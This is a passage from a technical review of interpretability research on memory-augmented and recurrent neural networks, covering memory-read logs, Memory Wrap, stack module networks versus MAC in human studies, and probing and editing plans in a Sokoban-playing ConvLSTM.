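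A deeper problem with the task is that a model hardly needs the story. The same people wrote the right and wrong endings, but in different styles. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) found that wrong endings were slightly shorter and used more negative words, such as "hates". Their simple classifier chose correctly 72.4% of the time without seeing the stories, slightly more often than the simplified DNC. If the DNC had ignored the stories too, it would have chosen the same ending whatever sentence it saw, and all three agreement figures would have been 100%. They weren't, so either the DNC used the story, or replacing four sentences with one disrupted the model.

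The style cues also matter for interpreting a comparison with LIME, a method that deletes words at random and estimates how much each one matters. LIME gave most of the weight to words in the endings and almost none to words in the story. Individual words in the story may in fact have mattered little, though La Rosa and colleagues treat the result as a limitation of LIME because they wanted to know which part of the story mattered. Memory tracking takes a few seconds, while LIME took about 15 minutes per example. But memory tracking is designed to rank only the story's sentences, so it can't reveal that the network chose mainly by the style of the ending.

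One published example shows how odd the rankings can look:

| Content of the sentence | Share of reads |
|---|---|
| First: Earl gets up early and brews coffee | 48.3% |
| Second: he needs a clear head at work | 47.4% |
| Third: the smell wakes the people he lives with | 0% |
| Fourth: they would like coffee as well | 4.2% |

The network correctly chose "All of his roommates made coffee". To justify this answer, a person would point to the last sentence, which the network almost never read. The ranking could still be faithful if the network was matching on "make some coffee" in the first sentence. It would then usefully show that the network had reached the right answer for a poor reason. To check this, someone would have to edit the first sentence.

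The results also depend on how many slots the log includes. On the development stories, the best sentence reproduced 75.6% of predictions when the log kept only the most-read slot at each step, and 71.1% when it kept 25. When the log included every slot above the median, the figure fell to 40.0%, below the 48.9% for the worst sentence. These numbers may be unreliable, because all the agreement figures for the development set are multiples of 1/45, which suggests that they came from far fewer than the about 187 stories it should have.

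### Removing and editing sentences

According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, removing the top-ranked sentences changes the network's prediction. The paper's experiments don't test this directly, because they always keep one sentence and remove the other three. A direct test would delete only the top-ranked sentence and compare the result with the result of deleting a random one.

The 2021 paper comes closer by editing a single story about two people who meet through an online game. The network was 88.95% confident in the happy ending. Its reads went mostly to the fourth sentence (39%), in which the couple meet in person, and the third (36%), in which they talk every day and fall in love. Changing the fourth to "They never met in person" lowered the confidence to 60.65%, and changing only the third, to "They never talked again", lowered it to 77.68%. With both changes, the network switched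 to the sad ending.

This is the right kind of evidence, because the log predicted which edits would matter. However, both edits introduce the word "never", which might favor a sad ending wherever it appears. Also, the second sentence received 21% of the reads, but replacing "One day, she met a nice boy there" with "One day, she played another game" left the confidence unchanged at 88.95%. This was the only story in which the researchers tested individual sentences.

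### Randomizing the network

An explanation can look sensible without depending on anything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this for methods that highlight the important parts of an image. Some methods produced nearly the same highlights after the researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones. They proposed comparing a network's explanations with those from an untrained network and, separately, with those from a network trained on shuffled labels.

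La Rosa and colleagues adapted both. The table shows test results in percent.

| Network | Correct endings | Agreement, best sentence | Agreement, worst sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 72.1 | 63.8 | 53.6 |
| Untrained | 50.8 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 58.6 | 51.8 | 62.8 |

In the untrained network, the ranking made no difference. La Rosa and colleagues take this to confirm that the method depends on what the network has learned. But even a ranking by sentence length could pass this version of the check, because an untrained network hasn't learned to depend on some sentences more than others. Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations themselves. The equivalent here would be to test whether the method ranks the sentences of the same story differently for the trained and untrained networks.

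The result for shuffled labels is stranger, because the network got 58.6% of new examples right when training on random labels should leave it no better than guessing. La Rosa and colleagues explain that many labels were still correct after shuffling. But with only two endings to choose from, a thorough shuffle makes about half the labels wrong, and these should cancel out what the network learns from the correct half. The shuffled labels therefore seem to have kept some of the original signal.

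More importantly, the least-read sentence reproduced the prediction more often (62.8% of the time) than the most-read one (51.8%). La Rosa and colleagues suggest that this network had learned to choose the ending least similar to what it read from memory. If so, the log was accurate but the usual interpretation of it was wrong, because the number of reads doesn't show how the network uses what it reads.

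### Two ways the credit goes astray

The thesis names two weaknesses of the method. The first is the bypass, which lets the final classifier make some predictions without using the memory. La Rosa suggests detecting these cases with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each read vector. The 2020 paper includes only an overall check. Setting the LSTM's output to zero lowered accuracy from 72.1% to 68.8%, so the reads alone were usually enough to choose an ending. But a classifier that never sees the story can get 72.4%, so the reads may have carried little more than information about the endings.

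The second weakness, which La Rosa calls input dispersion, is that the LSTM spreads each input over later steps. The vector that it writes at word $s$ depends on the whole story so far:

$$v_s = g(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_s)$$

The LSTM's hidden state still contains information about Sandra and the garden when the LSTM reaches the period in "Sandra went to the garden." It writes that information to a slot, which the log labels with the period. If the network later reads this slot to answer where Sandra is, the answer is attributed to the period. La Rosa found that scores for individual words were less reliable for this reason. Ranking whole sentences hides some of the problem, because the period and "garden" are in the same sentence, but information can also spread from one sentence to the next.

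Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found the same thing in networks that store an LSTM's hidden state for every word and then read all the states with a set of weights. On Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the weight. The stored states were very similar to each other. When they trained the LSTM to make its states more different, the weight on punctuation fell to 3.1%, while accuracy barely changed, from 95.6% to 95.4%. This supports the explanation that the spread of information causes the misplaced credit.

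Input dispersion gives a further reason to prefer a feedforward controller. If such a controller also gets no read vectors back, what it writes depends only on the current word:

$$v_s = g(x_s)$$

The log would then label each slot with the right input. If the controller does get read vectors back, earlier words can still influence later slots, but only through reads that the log records. The 2014 argument about the log's completeness therefore also applies to its labels. With an LSTM controller, the log can attach the wrong input even to information that did pass through the memory.

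La Rosa and colleagues did not try a feedforward controller, which would probably have done poorly on their tasks. If the agent in the maze receives only a symbol at each step, a controller without recurrence would write the same vector for every "north" in the corridor. With the record of write order gone, it would have no way to find the "north" from step 7 rather than the one from step 12. In a story, it would store "her" without any indication of who "her" is.

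### Memory Wrap

The next design by La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi avoids the problem by filling the memory with separate examples. *Memory Wrap* (2021) adds a memory to an image classifier, and each slot holds the encoding of one known training image. At each training step, the program draws 100 training images at random, and the classifier's encoder turns each one into a vector separately. The network learns how to encode images and how to use what it reads, but it doesn't learn what to write.

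To classify a new image, the network compares its encoding $e$ with every slot and computes

$$w = \text{sparsemax}\left(\cos(e, M)\right), \qquad v = M^{\top} w$$

The final layers receive both $e$ and $v$. Sparsemax weights sum to 1, like softmax weights, but sparsemax sets low weights to exactly zero. For three images with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of about 0.42, 0.38 and 0.19, while sparsemax gives 0.55, 0.45 and 0. Under sparsemax, the third image contributes nothing to the read vector, so nobody has to choose a cutoff for the log.

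The explanations are images. The highest-weighted image that the network puts in the same class as the input serves as an example of what the network treats as similar. The highest-weighted image from another class serves as a counterfactual, a similar image that the network classifies differently. According to the thesis, predictions are much less accurate when an image from another class has the highest weight overall, so a user can treat this as a warning.

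With little training data, the memory also improves accuracy. MobileNet, a small image classifier, was right 42.7% of the time without Memory Wrap and 66.9% with it when trained on 1,000 photos of house numbers. When trained on the full dataset, the two versions were about equally accurate.

Memory Wrap solves the labeling problem, but its final layers can still bypass the memory because they also receive the input's own encoding. The thesis reports that for MobileNet trained on 5,000 house numbers, the highest-weighted image in memory had the same predicted class as the input 94.5% of the time, compared with 11.7% for a random image from memory. This shows that the ranking finds similar images, but not that those images influenced the answer, since two images with similar encodings would tend to get the same class even if the final layers ignored the memory.

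La Rosa and colleagues also tested a version without the bypass, in which the final layers receive only the read vector. With 1,000 house numbers, its accuracy was 60.6%, below the full design but well above MobileNet alone. With 5,000, it matched the full design at about 88.7%. On some other networks and datasets, it did worse than the unmodified classifier. This version seems better for users who mainly want faithful explanations, where it loses little accuracy, because the final layers receive only a weighted sum of known images.

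However, a person who sees those images still has to guess which of their features mattered, because the encoder remains a black box. The network also consults this memory only once for each image, as a reference collection, so the memory carries nothing from one time step to the next, unlike the memory in the 2014 claim. *SIC*, a later image classifier, works in a similar way. It adds up an image's similarities to representative vectors taken from training images, and it also highlights the pixels that contributed.

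## A test of whether people understand the memory steps

In most of the cases so far, only the researchers who built or analyzed the network had judged its memory trace readable. Several designers of question-answering networks had suggested that their models' intermediate steps explain the answers, but Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) knew of no study that had checked whether the steps meant anything to humans. In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, they showed the steps of two models to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

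Both models answer questions about computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders from a collection called CLEVR. The questions take several steps to answer. For example, one asks whether there are any spheres to the left of a small gray block.

### MAC: one unit, repeated twelve times

The first model is MAC, short for Memory, Attention and Composition, which Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, built to be both accurate and transparent. It runs the same unit 12 times in a row and carries two vectors of 512 numbers from step to step, a control vector and a memory vector. Each step has three stages:

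1. The control unit gives every word of the question a weight and averages the words into a new control vector, which represents what this step should look for.
2. The read unit gives a weight to each of the 196 regions of the image, using the control vector and the current memory, and returns their weighted average $r_i$.
3. The write unit combines this average with the old memory.

In its basic form, the write is

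$$m_i = W[r_i, m_{i-1}] + b$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned. After the last step, a classifier chooses an answer from the final memory and the question.

MAC's memory is a hidden state, despite the names of its units, because it has no slots to write to. The read weights are easy to display as bright patches on the image, but they show which parts of the image a step read from, not what it stored.

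Hudson and Manning base their case for transparency on their own reading of such displays. One question refers to a purple cylinder only by its position relative to other objects. The weights fall first on a small blue block, then on the sphere in front of it, and finally on the cylinder. The example is convincing, but it comes from a version of MAC with only three steps.

### A stack of pictures

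Hu and colleagues' own model, the Stack Neural Module Network, replaces the uniform unit with nine modules, most named for what they should do. Its controller resembles MAC's control unit, but at each step it chooses a module as well as the words to give it. The modules pass results to each other on a stack. Each item on the stack is an attention map, a grid with one number for each region of the image, so a person can view it by laying it over the image.

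The stack starts with a uniform map at the bottom. For the question about the gray block, Hu and colleagues show the network using five modules:

| Step | Module | Popped from the stack | Pushed onto the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find ("small gray block") | nothing | map of the block |
| 2 | Transform ("left") | map of the block | map of what is left of the block |
| 3 | Filter ("spheres") | map of what is left of the block | map of spheres left of the block |
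| 4 | Filter | map from step 3 | filtered map |
| 5 | Answer | map from step 4 | nothing; the output is "yes" |

The entries describe what each module should do. Filter, for example, makes a new map of the objects it is looking for, then keeps the lower of the old and new values in each region. If a sphere to the left of the block has values of 0.8 on the old map and 0.9 on the new one, Filter keeps 0.8. A cube in the same area might have 0.8 and 0.1, so Filter keeps 0.1 and the cube fades from the map. The question seems to need only one Filter, and the trace does not show why the network used two.

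This question needs only one stored map at a time, but comparisons need more. To check whether a cube is the same color as the object left of a sphere, the network could run Find for the cube and then for the sphere, which puts the sphere's map on top of the cube's. Transform would then replace the sphere's map with a map of the object to its left. The cube's map would stay in place until Compare pops both.

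The table simplifies what happens, because the network doesn't really run one module at a time. To keep the model differentiable, every module $m$ runs at every step on its own copy of the stack, and the network averages the resulting stacks using the controller's weights:

$$A^{(t+1)} = \sum_m w^{(t)}_m A^{(t)}_m$$

Naming a single module leaves out little of the mixture, because the average entropy of the weights corresponds to more than 98% of the weight on one module. The name would be misleading if the weights were 0.5 for Find and 0.5 for Transform.

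Hu and colleagues trained two versions of their model. One learned from expert layouts, labels that give a suitable sequence of modules for each question, as well as from the answers, while the other learned from the answers alone.

Some information may also bypass the stack. Pahuja, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Structure Learning for Neural Module Networks*, describe the same model as passing a separate vector from one answering module to the next and on to the final classifier. Hu and colleagues describe no such vector. In their account, the model adds up the weighted scores from the answering modules. If Pahuja and colleagues' description is right, the maps are not a complete record.

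### Ratings and predictions

In the first part of the study, workers saw 200 examples from each model. Each display showed the image weights and the most heavily weighted words at every step, along with the model's answer. For the stack network, it also showed the name of the main module. Workers rated how clear the steps were, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear).

In the second part, Hu and colleagues hid the answer and asked workers to predict whether the model had got the question right. The sample had 100 successes and 100 failures from each model, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the predictions with 95% confidence intervals.

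| Model | Clarity, 1 to 4 | Correct predictions | Model's accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack network, expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Stack network, answers only | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

Both versions of the stack network scored almost one point higher than MAC for clarity, on a scale that spans only three points. With 200 examples per model, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

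The prediction results are much weaker. Only the stack network trained on answers alone has an interval that excludes 50%. It beat MAC by six percentage points, or 12 more correct predictions out of 200, but the margin of error on that difference is almost ten points. The version with expert layouts had the clearest steps and the worst predictions, although the gap in predictions could also be due to chance. Hu and colleagues conclude that their model helps users predict when it will succeed or fail, but the data support this only weakly for the version trained on answers alone and not at all for the version with expert layouts.

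They suggest that the version with expert layouts may have learned to imitate sensible-looking sequences of modules that don't reflect how it solves the problem. The study can't confirm this, because nobody changed a map on the stack to see whether the answer changed.

The prediction test may also have been harder for some models than for others. MAC gets about one question in 90 wrong, compared with one in 14 for the stack network trained on answers alone, so the 100 failures from MAC were more unusual cases. Hudson and Manning found that most of MAC's errors on CLEVR were off-by-one counts or involved objects largely hidden behind others. A display of image weights could look reasonable in either case.

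### What made the steps clearer

External memory doesn't deserve the credit for the stack network's higher ratings. The stack network has an external memory and MAC's memory is really a hidden state, but the workers never saw MAC's memory vector. They saw maps from both models, and both models use explicit reads and writes. The stack network had an advantage because its maps were the stored results themselves and each came with the name of an operation.

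Hu and colleagues ran MAC with its standard 12 steps, which they acknowledge is more than their own model uses on average. A worker might call a 12-step display unclear simply because it has more steps to follow. MAC's maps may also be harder to interpret because of where MAC places its attention. *Learning Dynamics of Attention* (2019) reports that MAC often spreads its attention over words far apart in the question, and that its maps vary greatly from one training run to another.

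The study could have separated these explanations with two simple controls, hiding the module names and using a version of MAC with about as many steps as the stack network. It would also have needed a plain recurrent network to test the 2014 claim itself. Hu and colleagues left out models without image or word weights because those models had nothing comparable to display. That is a fair practical reason, but the study therefore compares two models designed to be readable and includes no example of the opaque hidden state that external memory was supposed to improve on.

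Module names carry their own risk, because people may assume that a module does what its name suggests. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. Their networks judged whether a sentence correctly described a pair of photographs, and the researchers supplied the right sequence of modules. Experts marked the objects that each module should select in 536 examples. The researchers then scored the modules' selections with F1, as Merrill and colleagues did for parses, but on a scale from 0 to 1.

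The most accurate module network answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, but its modules scored only 0.11 out of a possible 0.89. In one example, Find gave meaningless values to most of the objects, yet the counting module after it produced the correct count of three. The counting module had access to the objects' visual features, so it could learn to do Find's task as well as its own. Restricting that access, training Find and Filter on labeled examples, and hiding the rest of the sentence from each module raised the module score to 0.47, with accuracy at 68.7%.

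These photographs are harder than CLEVR's images, and Hu and colleagues tested different networks. But the stack network's Answer module also receives visual features, weighted by the map it pops, and words from an LSTM that has read the whole question. Find could therefore perform part of Filter's function, or Answer part of Find's, while the display showed the same names. A worker who rated those steps as clear would have been rating the names as much as the computation.

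### Other tests with people

Hu and colleagues had no group that tried to predict success from the image and question alone, which matters because people can often tell which questions are hard. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) included such a group in a study of a different model, which answered questions about photographs. Someone who always guessed that the model was right would have been correct 58.3% of the time, and people with no explanation or practice were correct 62.7% of the time. Feedback on 50 practice examples raised this by 13 points. Showing people the model's image and word weights made no significant difference, with or without practice.

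Chandrasekaran and colleagues add in a footnote that they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations when they tried the task themselves. The same could happen to anyone who studies plots of their own network's memory.

Other studies of image-question models have reached different conclusions about whether such displays help. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), people predicted whether the model was correct with 57.2% accuracy without attention maps and 56.9% with them. They tended to trust the model whenever the map highlighted a relevant part of the image, even though a model can attend to the right place and still answer incorrectly. But *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) found that a richer set of explanations improved people's predictions when the model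 was wrong.

No later study seems to have tested how well people understand a log of a neural memory's reads and writes, or compared this with how well they understand a plain recurrent network. In the closest recent work, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people rate four kinds of reasoning text, which language models write before they answer. The raw text from DeepSeek R1 got the lowest ratings, but training on it produced the most accurate model in three out of four cases. Like Hu and colleagues' first test, this study measures how clear the steps seem, not whether people understand them correctly.

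In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted one had influenced it. Eighty people then answered 50 questions each, choosing which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

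One question shows why this was so hard. The later sentence stated that each sprint in a math problem was 60 meters. Deleting an earlier sentence that mentioned the 60 meters did not affect it, but deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did. The distance also appeared in the original problem, so the model could still find it there. The people who chose the sentence about 60 meters may therefore have been right that the model normally used it, even though the model didn't need it. A similar test on a memory trace would have to allow for the same fact being stored in two slots.

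## A Sokoban-playing network: reading a plan from hidden state

The 2014 claim compares external memories with hidden states, but the evidence so far is mostly about external memories. A fair comparison also needs a hidden state that researchers have worked hard to interpret. The best example is the hidden state of a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers can read from it where the network will push boxes dozens of moves later, and they can change those pushes by editing it.

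### Why hidden states looked opaque

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks trained on text. They found that each word generally changed almost every unit of the hidden state, and that a single unit could respond strongly to many different words. Inspecting units one by one is therefore unlikely to reveal much, so they measured how much each unit changed on average in response to each word, then grouped the most strongly linked units and words. The grouping shows what a set of units responds to, but not what the network still remembers 20 words later.

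Simpler tasks gave clearer results. One method is to find a network's fixed points, the states it stays in when it receives no new input. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks that classified the sentiment of a text combined their inputs along a line attractor, a continuous row of fixed points on which the network's position works like a running score. Across many tasks, the arrangement of fixed points was the same for plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs.

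Researchers also still extract finite-state automata from trained networks, as they did in the 1990s. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks*, made this easier by splitting the network into a recurrent layer, which carries information forward, and a feedforward layer, which combines that information with the current input to produce the output. Noise during training pushes the recurrent units toward +1 or −1, and a penalty on the weights leaves most of these units inactive.

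In one task, Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained networks to add two numbers digit by digit, which requires remembering only the carry. An ordinary recurrent network computes its output from the recurrent state alone, so in base 10 that state must distinguish 20 cases, one for each combination of output digit and carry. Their ordinary network made no errors on the test data, but of the ten units that stayed active, only one had a clear meaning, the carry. In the split network, two units stayed active, and both dealt with the carry.

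The split network resembles a Neural Turing Machine with a feedforward controller, except that it uses a hidden state instead of slots. Its hidden state was readable because the recurrent layer did little besides store information. On this small task, at least, separating memory from computation made the memory easier to interpret, even though it was not external.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small maze and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 grid, with a wall around the edge.

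The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learns from rewards by trial and error, with no built-in game rules or search procedure. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose hidden state is a stack of grids, called channels, each with one number per square of the board. The network updates the numbers at each square using those in the 3-by-3 block around it, with the same weights everywhere on the board. Each square also receives a summary of the whole board.

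The most studied version has three layers of 32 channels. It runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. On a board of 100 squares, the hidden state has 9,600 numbers and the LSTM cells have another 9,600, far more than the memory in the original Neural Turing Machine experiments.

Guez and colleagues found that the DRC solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. This suggested that the network was planning, but did not show what it computed during that time.

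### What probes recover

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to look for a plan. Each probe received only the 32 cell values for one square in one layer. One type predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, or that the agent would never do so. The other predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square.

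Such a probe has only 160 parameters, so it can do little planning by itself. As a check, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the raw board, and these did far worse. The original probes hardly improved when they were also given the eight neighboring squares, so the information about a square is mostly stored at that square.

The predictions form routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. In some examples the arrows extended forward from a box, and in others backward from a target. Sometimes the network started with an obvious but blocked route and replaced it with a longer one. To measure this process, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games. Over the 15 extra ticks, the arrows became better predictions of what the agent later did.

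In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained another DRC and tested their probes on harder levels. The probe for box pushes had an F1 score of 86.4% and predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead.

The researchers also used this probe to explain why the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. When it began to circle, its plan was worse than at the same point in other games (an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68%). The plan then grew by about 2.0 squares per step, compared with 1.4 at other times. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circling disappeared. The circling seems to give the network more time to plan, which nobody could have confirmed from a record of its moves alone.

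### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. If $g_{x,y}$ is the cell state at a square and $w_k$ is the vector that a probe uses to detect direction $k$, the edit is simply

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent normally solved by the short route. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the long route's direction at its start. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels where the agent had to walk a different way and 200 where it had to push a box a different way. For comparison, they tried random vectors of similar size. The table gives success rates in percent.

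| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network along the short route. But the probe vectors did better in every layer, usually by a wide margin.

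In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they tried to change individual pushes in standard levels instead of specially designed ones. The agent pushed the box in the direction they chose 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures were sensible, because the agent avoided pushes that would have left a box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate was 82.5%.

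The probe for the agent's own movements was much less useful for control. Its F1 score was 72.3%, but edits based on it worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the more generous count. Probes could therefore read two kinds of information from the same hidden state but could hardly change one of them.

When the researchers stopped enforcing a bad plan, the network usually made a better one and followed it. It can do this because it receives the whole board as input at every step. A network that has to copy a sequence must store its input, but a Sokoban network can reconstruct much of its plan from the current board. Its hidden state therefore doesn't contain all the information behind a move.

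### From probes to single channels

A probe combines many numbers, which makes it hard to see what the network itself does with them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network by hand and could often read the plan without a probe. In a "right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box to the right when the box is there.

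The researchers identified 20 channels for the boxes' movements, 10 for the agent's and 29 that combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Another 8 channels represent the next move, and 8 mark objects such as targets. The researchers could not recognize a pattern in the remaining 21.

Some path channels represent moves in the near future, and others represent moves more than about ten steps away. This matters when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and then a short-term channel stores it.

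To test the labels, the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute their values from its latest input and the other channels. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 unlabeled channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. So the path channels carry much of what the network needs from one step to the next, though the unlabeled channels may carry some too.

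Directly editing the channels changed a move 86.3% of the time for boxes and 53.2% for the agent, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the earlier probes by the generous count. The improvement is within the margin of error for boxes but large for the agent. The researchers think the probes had relied partly on channels that were only correlated with the plan. Editing the channels for the next move worked about 99% of the time, but this is little evidence of planning because those channels come just before the output.

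The labels are approximate. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to reproduce each channel's values with a linear combination of the objects on the board and the agent's future moves. The correlation with the real values was 0.66 for the box channels, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. It was 0.48 for the channels that combine directions, not much above the 0.40 for channels without a label. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because yes-or-no features can't represent a half-formed plan or one that the network later rejects. Using only the objects on the board gave correlations below 0.20, so the channels do contain information about future moves.

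### How the network builds a route

Once Taufeeque and colleagues could read the plan from single channels, they could look at the weights between those channels to see how the plan forms. Suppose a box is in column 2 of an empty row and its target is in column 6. The agent must push the box right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. In a simplified account, the network first activates the "right" channel at column 2, where the box is, and at column 5, next to the target. One set of weights then spreads this activity one square to the right and another spreads it one square to the left, which activates the channel at columns 3 and 4 and completes the route.

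Other weights let a route turn a corner by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. These are weaker, so routes tend to continue straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights spread these values back along the route, erasing its last few squares so that an alternative can develop. If two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

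The researchers tested the erasing mechanism on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which part of a plan had weakened sharply next to a negative value. When they made the negative value positive, the neighboring part of the plan survived in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers suggest that the second figure is lower because negative values also have other functions in the short-term channels.

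According to this account, the network doesn't compare the lengths of routes. It usually takes the shorter route because that one is complete sooner. This leads to a more surprising prediction, that the network should be able to choose a longer route if enough of it is already filled in. The researchers tested this on a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares, placing both in the starting hidden state with two squares missing from each. The network chose the long route. When three squares were missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short route. The test used only one level, but few explanations of a memory trace have made such a specific prediction and had it confirmed.

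The weights also explained a failure on larger boards, where the activity faded before a long route was complete. The original network could solve simple zigzag mazes only up to 15 by 15 squares. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 extended this to 25 by 25. Larger multipliers sometimes made the activity chaotic.

Using probes in 2024, the researchers found no evidence that the network held several plans at once, and they concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search among alternatives. Later analysis of the channels found two rival routes present at the same time before one suppressed the other. A probe that chooses one direction per square would tend to hide this, so the earlier conclusion may have been partly a result of the method.

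### What made this state readable

The layout of the hidden state probably helped most. Each number belongs to a particular square on the board, and because updates are mostly local, information about a square tends to stay near it. The state is therefore much like an external memory with 100 slots. Its fixed link to the board is an advantage over a Neural Turing Machine, where any slot could hold anything.

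Most channels are shifted by about a square relative to the board, and the researchers had to estimate the shift for each one. The network also updates every square at every tick, so it has no useful log of reads and writes. Its numbers are easy to locate because their positions roughly match squares on the board, not because the network accesses only a few slots at a time, as a Neural Turing Machine does.

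It also helped that Bush and colleagues could choose what to look for before training any probes, because a list of squares and directions describes a Sokoban plan almost completely. No comparable list exists for everything a network might remember about a paragraph of text.

The names of the network's parts were less helpful for locating the plan. It mostly travels through the hidden state and its recurrent weights, although an LSTM's cell is supposed to provide long-term storage. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell values with their averages at the start of each step, performance fell by only 21%, but doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level.

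Reading this state took far more work than reading a memory plot, as it did with the GRUs that repeated sequences. Two sets of probes and a manual inspection of 96 channels gave only a partial account, which doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes its plan.

But the evidence that the network uses what researchers read from its hidden state is again much stronger than for a memory plot, because the edits to Sokoban networks cover thousands of moves. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more networks trained from different random starting points. A simple automatic method found 28 to 36 planning channels in each, and similar weights for extending routes.

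This difference in evidence has little to do with the kind of memory. Overwriting a slot is at least as easy as editing a hidden state, so *Neural Turing Machines* could have included that experiment. The paper may have left it out because it already had a readable picture of the memory.

### Recurrent networks without a board

Most hidden states have no spatial layout, so researchers usually look for meaningful directions, which are weighted combinations of units. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) tests such directions particularly well. Its agents normally took about 250 steps to settle into a stable pattern of behavior, but only about 50 when they started with a hidden state from an agent that had already settled. The time stayed at about 50 steps when the researchers randomized everything in that state except the directions their analysis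 had picked out, and returned to about 250 when they randomized only those directions. The chosen directions therefore contained the useful information, and the rest of the state could not replace them.

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) studies GRUs and LSTMs that track the combined effect of successive rearrangements of five objects. The 60 possible results can be divided into equal-sized classes called cosets. The researchers averaged the hidden states for each class and looked for the directions in which the averages differed. Three directions were enough for all three GRUs and one LSTM, while the other two LSTMs needed seven. These directions compactly describe where the class is stored, but they do not show how much else the hidden state contains.

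A network's mechanism can't be predicted from its task alone. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025), networks had to withhold a response for a fixed delay. In some networks, the hidden state drifted slowly along a line of nearly fixed points, while in others it followed a repeating loop. Both kinds responded correctly and on time, so only an analysis of the hidden state could tell them apart.

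Linear methods can also miss a code completely, as they did with the onion representation that Csordás and colleagues found in small GRUs. This code gives each symbol a direction and marks its position by the vector's size. A nonlinear probe failed too, but one designed to remove one symbol at a time was almost perfect. The code probably saves space, because it needs only 30 directions for 30 symbols. With nine positions, giving each combination of symbol and position its own direction would take 270, which is a lot to fit into a hidden state of 64 numbers.

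The same study shows that a successful edit doesn't prove an explanation is right. Edits based on this code worked 94% of the time in the largest GRUs, even though those networks stored each position in its own part of the hidden state. Csordás and colleagues think the edits could imitate the real mechanism closely enough to work because the gates in all the networks close one after another or gradually over the sequence. The Sokoban edits are good evidence that the path channels matter, but a somewhat different account of what the channels represent might predict the same results.

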